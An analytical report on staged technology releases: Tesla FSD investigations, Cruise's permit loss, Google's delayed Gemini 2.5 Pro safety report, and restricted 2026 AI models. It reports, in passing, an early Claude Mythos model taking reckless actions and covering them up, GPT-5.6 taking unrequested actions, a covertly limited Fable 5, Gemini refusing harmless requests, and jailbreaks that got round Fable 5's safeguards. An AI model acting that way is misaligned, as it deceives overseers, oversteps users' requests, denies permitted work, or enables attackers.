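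The remedy was a free software update, which Tesla expected to send out within weeks. Tesla paused new installations in the meantime, but customers who already had FSD Beta could keep using it. A remote update has an advantage over an ordinary recall because many owners never bring their cars in for repair. However, Tesla said in its recall report only that the update "will improve" how the software handles the four situations. It did not specify a test the new version had to pass or how much better it had to be.

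One of the four behaviors has since been reported again. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using the software, citing four crash reports, six complaints and one media report of cars going straight from turn-only lanes or turning from through lanes. These may be different faults from the one Tesla fixed in 2023, but the public record does not show how well that fix worked.

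### From "Beta" to "Supervised"

In March 2024 Tesla replaced "Beta" in the software's name with "Supervised". Unlike when a drug's approval is converted, no outside body had set a test for leaving beta or accepted evidence that the software had passed it. NHTSA's later investigations cover the software under both names.

"Supervised" is arguably the better warning, since it describes what drivers have to do. But Tesla kept the words "Full Self-Driving", and its advertising had already caused trouble in California. From May 2021, Tesla said on its website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announces the department's decision that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading.

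According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names for years and that the case violated the company's right to free speech. The first argument is a fair criticism of the DMV, which reached its decision more than four years after the advertisements began, but the delay did not make the advertisements more accurate.

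A judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The California DMV instead gave the company 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot", and Tesla stopped using it in its California marketing, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla has also sued to overturn the false advertising ruling.

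Tesla's public statements still sometimes contradict its warnings, much as some sellers of Covid-19 antibody tests contradicted the required disclaimer. In a July 2 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA lists 15 examples and asks whether each implies more automation than the system has. When one driver asked whether he could text while using the software, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Tesla also posted a video of drivers dancing and moving their seats back until the steering wheel was out of reach.

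### The federal investigations

The most advanced federal investigation concerns poor visibility. FSD relies on cameras alone, so sun glare, fog or dust can block its view of the road. It is meant to detect this and warn the driver in time. NHTSA started investigating in October 2024 after four crashes, and NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records the decision to upgrade the case in March 2026. By then the case covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either gave no warning that its cameras were impaired or gave one only immediately before impact.

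The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, but Tesla did not report it to NHTSA until June 27, 2024. Tesla began developing an update to the system that detects poor visibility the next day. It concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also wants to know why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime.

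The upgraded investigation covers about 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA planned to examine six more recent incidents. The agency asked Tesla to answer its July 2026 letter by August 12. The case still appears to be open three years after the fatal crash.

The other main investigation, into traffic violations, covers about 2.9 million cars. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the agency had 58 reports when it opened the case, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. Some cars had run red lights, and others had entered oncoming lanes. Several had failed at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. Tesla got an extension until February 2026 for part of its reply to NHTSA, which does not appear to have upgraded or closed the case.

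NHTSA is asking in particular whether the software acts so unexpectedly that drivers have no time to intervene. If it does, Tesla's main safeguard is weak even when drivers are attentive.

On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of driverless Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The same day, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the vehicles met federal standards, so passengers could ride before the audit was finished.

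### California's three permits

California has required permits to test automated cars with a driver since 2014. In 2018 it added separate permits for testing without a driver and for deployment, which means offering the cars to the public outside a test. The table shows the main requirements as they stood in 2023.

| Permit | Main evidence required | Main reports owed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Prior tests under controlled conditions, trained test drivers, $5 million in insurance or equivalent | Collisions within 10 days; yearly figures for miles driven and disengagements |
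| Testing without a driver | Certification that the car can drive itself in stated conditions, a remote link to the car, a plan for dealing with police and firefighters | The same |
| Deployment | A summary of testing, a statement of where and when the car can operate, a crash data recorder, compliance with federal vehicle standards | Safety defects |

A disengagement occurs when the software gives up control or the test driver takes over. Disengagement figures are hard to compare because companies test in different places and decide differently when a driver should step in. But each company also reports the miles it drives, so outsiders can at least calculate a rate per mile.

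Companies may not charge passengers for rides during testing, a restriction similar to the old ban on carrying paying passengers in experimental aircraft. Tesla charged thousands of dollars for software it still called a beta.

The permits also have weaknesses. The department relies heavily on companies' own certifications, and the requirement for yearly disengagement reports ended at deployment, just as a service could begin to grow. A company needs separate approval from a state commission to carry passengers. Still, these requirements have not prevented driverless services from growing. Waymo, Google's sister company, was completing more than a million trips a month across its cities in 2025, according to Heise's *US authority investigates*.

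### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, went through all three stages. In September 2021 it received its deployment permit, which at first covered only parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at speeds up to 30 miles per hour. In August 2023 the passenger commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire truck, and the motor vehicle department asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated.

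On October 2 a human driver in another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met regulators the next day. The motor vehicle department said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later found that staff had tried to play it all but had connection problems, and that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm found no evidence of intent to deceive, but Cruise knew about the dragging, the most important fact about the crash, and did not tell regulators at the meeting.

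On October 24 the department immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with no fixed end date. Its two main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so it could still work on the fault. It soon stopped driverless operations in other states too, and in November it recalled 950 cars to correct the software.

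The omission was serious because it hid the part of the crash that Cruise was most responsible for. A human driver caused the first collision, and a person driving the Cruise car might also have hit the woman. But the car then moved off with her trapped underneath. Without knowing that, the department would have had much less reason to keep other Cruise cars off the road.

Cruise had left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA as well. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty for the omission, and later a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing the cost and growing competition.

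The comparison with Tesla is not entirely fair to NHTSA, which normally has to show that a product has a safety defect before it can force a recall, whereas California could suspend a permission it had granted. Still, the comparison shows how much a permit can speed up withdrawal. Tesla could have complied with an equivalent suspension by switching the feature off remotely, without taking people's cars away.

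### The federal crash-reporting order

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which automated driving or driver assistance was on at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. Companies originally had one day after learning of the most serious crashes to report them, but a revision that took effect in June 2025 gives them five days in most cases. The revision also ended reporting of driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing, so totals from before and after it are not comparable.

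Tesla has often missed these deadlines. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 100 reports that may have been late. Tesla reported many crashes several months or more after they happened (NHTSA, 2025). It blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency had learned of from a news article. Tesla asked for confidential treatment of parts of its reply (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025).

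The public gets even less information than NHTSA. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that the federal records are redacted and do not show whether Autopilot or FSD was on. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes similar redactions in the case of a man killed in New Jersey.

A report that driver-assistance software was on during a crash doesn't mean that the software caused it. In June 2026, a Tesla that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Investigators then found that the driver had pressed the accelerator to the floor, which suggested the software was not to blame, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

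The order's biggest limitation is that it does not require companies to report how many miles their systems drive. Tesla accounts for 2,308 of the more than 2,600 reported crashes involving driver assistance in Heise's 2025 article, but Tesla also has the largest fleet with such systems. Its cars send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers may never hear about a similar crash. Tesla's large share is therefore weak evidence that its software is more dangerous than anyone else's.

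### Whether wide use produced better evidence

Tesla defends wide release by arguing that only a huge fleet will meet enough rare situations to make the software safe. The argument has some force. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a developer would need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its system was no worse. A hundred test cars that each covered 50,000 miles a year would take 50 years to drive that far, while a million customers who each used the software for 10 miles a day would take 25 days.

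But Tesla has also exaggerated what its mileage shows. In one post that NHTSA quotes, the company said that its global fleet drove half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD could therefore "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". That is about 75 billion miles a year, or more than 10,000 miles for each of the roughly seven million cars Tesla had built by late 2024, so people must have driven most of those miles themselves. Recordings of those trips can help train the software, but they do not show how safely it drives.

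Tesla's published safety comparisons are hard to check. In June 2026, US senators asked for proof of its claim that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). Any such comparison has to account for the age of the cars and the kinds of road. It also measures the software and its driver together, so a trip where the driver prevents a crash counts in the software's favor.

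*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with deployed airbags from January to September 2026, up from about 350 a year earlier, and argues that crashes have grown faster than miles driven. The increase is worrying, but some of it may come from better reporting or from a shift toward city driving, which is harder and rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles between two Tesla reports about a year apart. The crash count also does not separate FSD from Tesla's other driver-assistance systems.

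NHTSA also lacked the data it needed to calculate a crash rate. In its July 2026 letter, more than five years after the first customers received the beta, it asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024.

Tesla's own records were also incomplete. The company told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labeling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes in which FSD was on, and the agency believes some crashes may have gone unreported as a result. This seriously weakens the argument for wide release, since a large fleet produces useful safety evidence only if the developer can tell when its software was driving. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and crash data for download, so commercial secrecy does not seem to be a good reason for withholding such figures.

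## Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental"

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a safety report until 22 days later. That report was short, and Google published detailed results on dangerous capabilities only 34 days after the release. It explained the delay by calling the model "experimental", although by then anyone could use it for free. Google had promised governments in 2023 and 2024 that it would report on its models, and neither set of promises makes an exception for experimental ones.

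### Three weeks without a safety report

Google's launch announcement, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), called the model the company's most intelligent and reported leading scores on many benchmarks, but did not mention safety tests. On the first day, developers could try the model for free in Google AI Studio, and subscribers to the paid Gemini Advanced plan could select it in the Gemini app. Developers using the free service could each send only 25 requests a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025).

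Google widened access within days. On March 28, Google (2025) announced that customers of Workspace, its office software, could use the model in the Gemini app. A day later it opened the model to everyone with the app, including free users. Android Authority (2025) reproduces Google's post, in which the company said it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". TIME puts the number of free users in the hundreds of millions.

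Journalists soon asked where the safety report was. On April 2 a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, replied that the company had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) point out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the spokesperson did not say whether the British or American government institutes that test AI models had examined the model.

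On April 3 Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, gave the news site TechCrunch a fuller explanation, which TIME recounts. Doshi said there was no report because the release was experimental. She said Google releases such models in a limited way to collect feedback and improve them, and that it would publish the report at the production launch. She added that Google had already run safety tests.

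The next day Google began charging for the model. Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro* announced a "public preview" for paying developers. Those on the highest tier could send 2,000 requests a minute with no daily limit, which allows up to 2.9 million a day. Google also kept the free experimental version running, and the software developer Willison noted that it was the same model.

Doshi's account of a limited release fitted the first four days but was out of date when Doshi gave it. A better argument for waiting is that test results may change as the developer improves the model. But Google could have published the results it had and updated them later, as it did in May, when it put results for the March model and a newer version side by side in one report.

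### What Google published in April

On April 16 Google published the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). Most of the card's figures compare the model's abilities with those of competitors. The safety results are in one small table, which compares the model with an older one, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on five automated tests. Violations of Google's content rules in text, for example, had fallen by 3.6 percentage points. Google said the model's main safety limitations were that it refused harmless requests and sometimes sounded "preachy".

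The card listed tests Google had done for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results from them or from red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities soon, and a detailed technical report after the model became generally available.

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and described "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that he saw two possible explanations: Google had not finished its safety tests, or it had finished them but decided to withhold the results until it released the model to all users. Withholding them for that reason would have been strange, since every user of the Gemini app had already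 had access for more than two weeks.

Google added the detailed results on April 28. TIME describes a 17-page document in which Google reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google also mentioned outside testers for the first time, without naming them.

The results contained a warning that outsiders could have used earlier. Google defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards, and sets lower alert thresholds to give itself time to prepare. The May 9 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that the March model had reached the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks, but had not reached any critical level. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. Companies that defend computer networks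 would also have had reason to prepare, but could not while the result was secret.

It is unclear when Google ran these tests. In the April card, Google wrote that its evaluations "were held prior to release", but that card was for the "preview", so "release" could mean the preview release on April 4 rather than the experimental release on March 25. In the May version, Google removed those words and said its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. The removal may have been ordinary editing, but Google may have relied on the Gemini 2.0 tests when it released Gemini 2.5 to the public, and tested the new model for dangerous capabilities afterwards.

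Relying on an earlier model is not necessarily reckless, because Google sets its alert thresholds far enough below the critical levels that a model under them should have no dangerous successor before the next round of tests. That prediction held in this case. However, Google's method also calls for new tests after an exceptional jump in capability, and the company had advertised Gemini 2.5 as "a big leap" in coding.

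The May version also shows how provisional the first figures were. In April, Google reported that the model broke its rules on images 4.2 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro did. In May, it put the improvement for the same model at 0.8 points. Google had changed its tests in between and warned readers not to compare the two figures. Developers can handle such changes by dating and revising their reports, so the changes are a poor reason to leave users with no figures.

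### The commitments Google had signed

In July 2023, Google and six other companies agreed at the White House to the voluntary commitments in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), which cover testing, security and public reporting. In May 2024, Google also signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024). These deal mainly with severe risks, but also include a general promise to "publicly report" what models can do and where they fall short.

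| Commitment | Wording | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| White House, reports | "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" | Published a short report after 22 days and a fuller one after 34 |
| White House, contents | Include "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment" | Gave no red-teaming results in the first report |
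| Seoul commitments, paragraph I | Assess risks "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system" | Said that it had tested the model internally before release |
| Seoul commitments, paragraph VIII | "Explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risks | Mentioned unnamed testers in April; named some in August |

The White House commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Nolan and Kahn concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly covered. Google might have argued otherwise, because its own table showed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead on one coding benchmark and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 ahead on factual accuracy. That argument would be hard to defend, because the commitments refer to "overall" power and Google itself presented the model as leading the field.

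*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when eight more companies signed the commitments in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Gemini 2.5 Pro would clearly have qualified under that wording too.

Google's best defense is that neither text sets a deadline, so a late report does not plainly violate the wording. But the White House text justifies reporting on the grounds that "users should understand the known capabilities and limitations" of the systems they use, and someone who used the model in March could not learn its limitations from a report that appeared in mid-April. Both texts base the duty on a model's abilities and its release to the public, so calling the release experimental makes no difference.

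Google's record on outside testing is harder to defend. After the letter from parliamentarians in August, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts, including the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that the institute received the model only after the release on March 25. The institute's work could therefore have helped Google find problems later but could not have influenced the decision to release. TIME does not report when the other testers got access.

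PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google broke the spirit of paragraph I and the letter of paragraph VIII. The complaint about paragraph I is fairly weak, because Google said it had tested the model and the paragraph calls for outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The complaint about paragraph VIII is much stronger. The words "if at all" would have allowed Google to answer that no government had tested the model, but Google left the question open when reporters asked directly in April and did not answer it until August.

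No one was responsible for settling the dispute. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, using what each had made public by the end of 2024, and found an average of 53%. They note that the White House never created a way to monitor whether companies kept their promises, and they recommend more specific wording and public progress reports, for example after six months. Google risked only criticism, whereas a drug company that misses a deadline under accelerated approval still has to provide the evidence to a regulator that can withdraw the drug.

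### The parliamentarians' letter

On August 29, 2025, 60 members of the UK Parliament accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organized their open letter, and signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. The signatories wrote that calling a publicly accessible model experimental "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations". PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now puts the number of parliamentarians at 63.

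Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, sets out what they asked Google to do:

- Define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible.
- Publish safety reports on a set timeline for every future release.
- Name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, and say when they did so.

The first request most directly addresses preview labels. The Seoul text requires companies to assess risks before "deploying" a model but does not define the word, so a company can argue that an experimental release is not a deployment. Under the parliamentarians' definition, Google would have deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, whatever it called the model.

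Google rejected the accusation. In April it had called the suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". In August it said that it was fulfilling them and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The statement about safety checks was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a reader would naturally assume that the institute's checks came before release.

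Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory of the letter, compared Google to a car maker that asks customers for feedback when their brakes fail. The comparison is too harsh if Google had finished its tests before March 25, as it says it had. But the public had no way to check this, and a company that had skipped the tests could have made the same statement.

### Gemini 2.0 Pro

Gemini 2.0 Pro, the experimental model with no model card on Google DeepMind's list, seems never to have had its own safety report. Willison noted that by April 4, 2025, Google was retiring it in favor of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

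Google did test the older model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and compared the two models' results on dangerous capabilities in the May 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some information about Gemini 2.0 Pro therefore became public, but only in its replacement's model card, when Google was already withdrawing the older model. Yet Google (2025) had written in February 2025 that it "regularly" published model cards and technical reports.

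### Late and missing reports since 2025

Other developers also released models without timely reports in 2025, for reasons unrelated to a preview label. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a report on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. That April, it declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". Other OpenAI models did beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, but OpenAI advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o. Safety tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, and without a report on GPT-4.1, outsiders could not tell whether those risks had grown.

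The table compares these cases with some of Google's later previews. Google's dates are those on its list of model cards.

| Model | Public access | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Before April 2025 | None of its own |
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2025 | 22 days later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | 22 days later; fuller results after 34 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned |
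| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | None by late August, according to TIME |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 17, 2025 | Same day |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | Same day |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | February 26, 2026 | Same day |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | March 3, 2026 | Same day |

Google has clearly become faster at publishing model cards. Google DeepMind lists the date it published or last updated each card, so a card that still carries the launch date must have existed by then. Google seems to have kept publishing cards by launch day later in 2026, when it was releasing models more often. Its cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash are dated May 19 and September 2, which are 106 days apart, and *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) gives the same interval. This match is weaker evidence, because two equally late cards would also be 106 days apart. The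 list also has a card for Gemini 4 Argon, dated October 13.

The criticism in 2025 and the prospect of California's reporting rule, which took effect in January 2026, may have contributed to the change. But we can tell from the dates only that a report existed, not how detailed it was. The model card Google published on April 16 contained little detail, and publishing it on March 25 would not have changed that.

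Google also showed in 2025 that it could delay a release to allow more safety work. In May it announced Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro considers several possible answers before it responds. Google explained in *Gemini 2.5* that it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and expert advice, and it gave the mode to trusted testers first. The Deep Think model card is dated August 1. Google could have released Gemini 2.5 Pro the same way in March, collecting feedback from a limited group while it finished the report.

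## Claude Mythos Preview and the restricted AI releases of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only about 50 organizations and published a safety report of more than 240 pages about it. Google had done nearly the reverse a year earlier with Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving wide access to the model before publishing its safety report. OpenAI and Google also restricted new models later in 2026, and in June the US government began to decide who could use some of them. The restrictions gave developers time to build safeguards and defenders time to repair software. But Anthropic described only in general terms what would end its restriction, and the government gave few reasons for the ones it imposed.

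### Why Anthropic withheld the model

In testing, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders can use this ability to repair software, but criminals could use it to break into systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, gives this as the main reason for not making the model generally available.

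Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, because the company had concluded under that policy that catastrophic risks from the model remained low. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found it alarming that the policy had missed the danger, and somewhat reassuring that Anthropic withheld the model anyway. Both reactions are reasonable, but when withholding a model is voluntary, the company can decide differently next time.

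According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model went to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

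Anthropic called this arrangement a "research preview", the same words that OpenAI had used for the public launch of ChatGPT.

According to Anthropic, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. Publishing them all at once would have helped attackers, so for many unrepaired flaws the company published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the flaw's details. Nobody can recover the details from the hash, but once Anthropic reveals them, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the company had them in April. This is a good way for a developer to commit to evidence it can't yet safely publish.

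### What Anthropic disclosed, and when

The Mythos Preview card was the first Anthropic had written for a model it was not releasing generally. The company included even tests that mattered little for a model used by a few security teams, such as tests of political bias. It also reported unflattering findings. Early versions of the model had occasionally taken reckless actions and in some cases covered them up, and Anthropic had found problems in its own safety processes after its staff started using the model.

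The system card did not appear until 42 days after Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on February 24. Before allowing that use, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. It had never held such a review before internal use. Mowshowitz thinks this was potentially the most important decision of all, because a badly misaligned model could do harm before any outsider had access to it.

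Many outside partners had also been using the model for several weeks by April 7. Anthropic could brief 50 organizations privately, so the delay was less serious than Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But some of the partners run systems that millions of people depend on, and those people had no way of knowing that the partners were using an unreleased model with known faults on those systems.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

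On June 2, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries would get access once they met its security requirements. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or about 200 per partner. Checking and repairing the flaws had become harder than finding them. Anthropic added that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had "yet to develop".

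One week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic now called its safeguards robust enough for general release. Solving the problem had probably taken longer than a week, since the company later said that it had doubled its safeguards team in the month before launch and that testers had been attacking the safeguards for weeks. The June 2 post may have been out of date. But Anthropic did not say in either post what standard the safeguards had to meet, so outsiders could not tell what had changed.

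The new model came in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 was for Glasswing partners and had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests on risky topics. When a classifier detects one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported in its launch post that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

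Anthropic also reported attempts to break the safeguards. Participants in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behavior. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic disclosed this at launch and said it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks completely.

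The company also began keeping all traffic on both models, including business traffic, for 30 days to investigate attacks. This rule depends on how capable a model is, so it covers the finished public product as well as the restricted one.

Another safeguard limited Fable 5's usefulness for developing rival AI models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" over this limit. Within two days, Anthropic changed the safeguard so that it openly switched to an Opus model. The change log of the *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) shows that Anthropic had described the original limit there. But few users will look for such a limit in a report of more than 300 pages, so describing it there does not replace a short notice when the limit applies.

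### The Commerce Department's order

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it an escalation in the use of export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology.

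The department's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak. If so, export controls were poorly suited to the problem, because a way around a safeguard is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. The order led to a full withdrawal only because Anthropic couldn't separate the users it covered from the rest.

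Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risks beyond those of other public models. He said that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The evidence suggests that the jailbreak added little danger, but much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the answer.

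The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 it let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Restoring the version with fewer safeguards first is defensible because a few vetted defenders pose less risk than the general public. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed an export license. 9to5Mac reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government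 on future releases, and report malicious activity.

These steps may not fully explain the reversal. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that several outlets credited industry criticism and fear of foreign competition, reasons officials had not given. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

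Governments sometimes need to stop a product quickly, as the deaths of patients on Elevidys showed. The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 within hours, much faster than California suspended Cruise's permits. However, California gave its reasons when it acted, and Cruise had broken the published terms of its permit. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

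### GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models, led by GPT-5.6 Sol, on June 26. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the models' capabilities to the US government, which asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. The company said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. O'Brien reports that the administration approved the roughly 20 customers and that OpenAI did not name them.

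The request went further than an executive order of June 2, which had set up a voluntary system of government testing before release.

OpenAI published a full safety report, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the same day. OpenAI rated the models "High" for risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons, one level below its top rating. It also disclosed that the models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions users had not asked for, although this remained rare. It promised an updated report at general availability.

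OpenAI kept that promise on July 9, when it released the models to everyone after 13 days of restricted access. In the meantime, CAISI had evaluated the models and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026).

Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld the model, its most powerful, from the public "for now". Argon's model card is dated October 13, but the date does not show whether Google has since widened access.

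| Model | First users | Safety report | What ended the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations | April 7, weeks after some partners got access | Never opened to the public; Mythos 5 replaced it |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Same day | Its successor is still limited to vetted users |
| Claude Fable 5 | The public, for three days | Same day | The government lifted its order on June 30 |
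| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 approved customers | Same day | General release on July 9, after government tests |
| Gemini 4 Argon | A restricted group | Card dated October 13 | Unclear |

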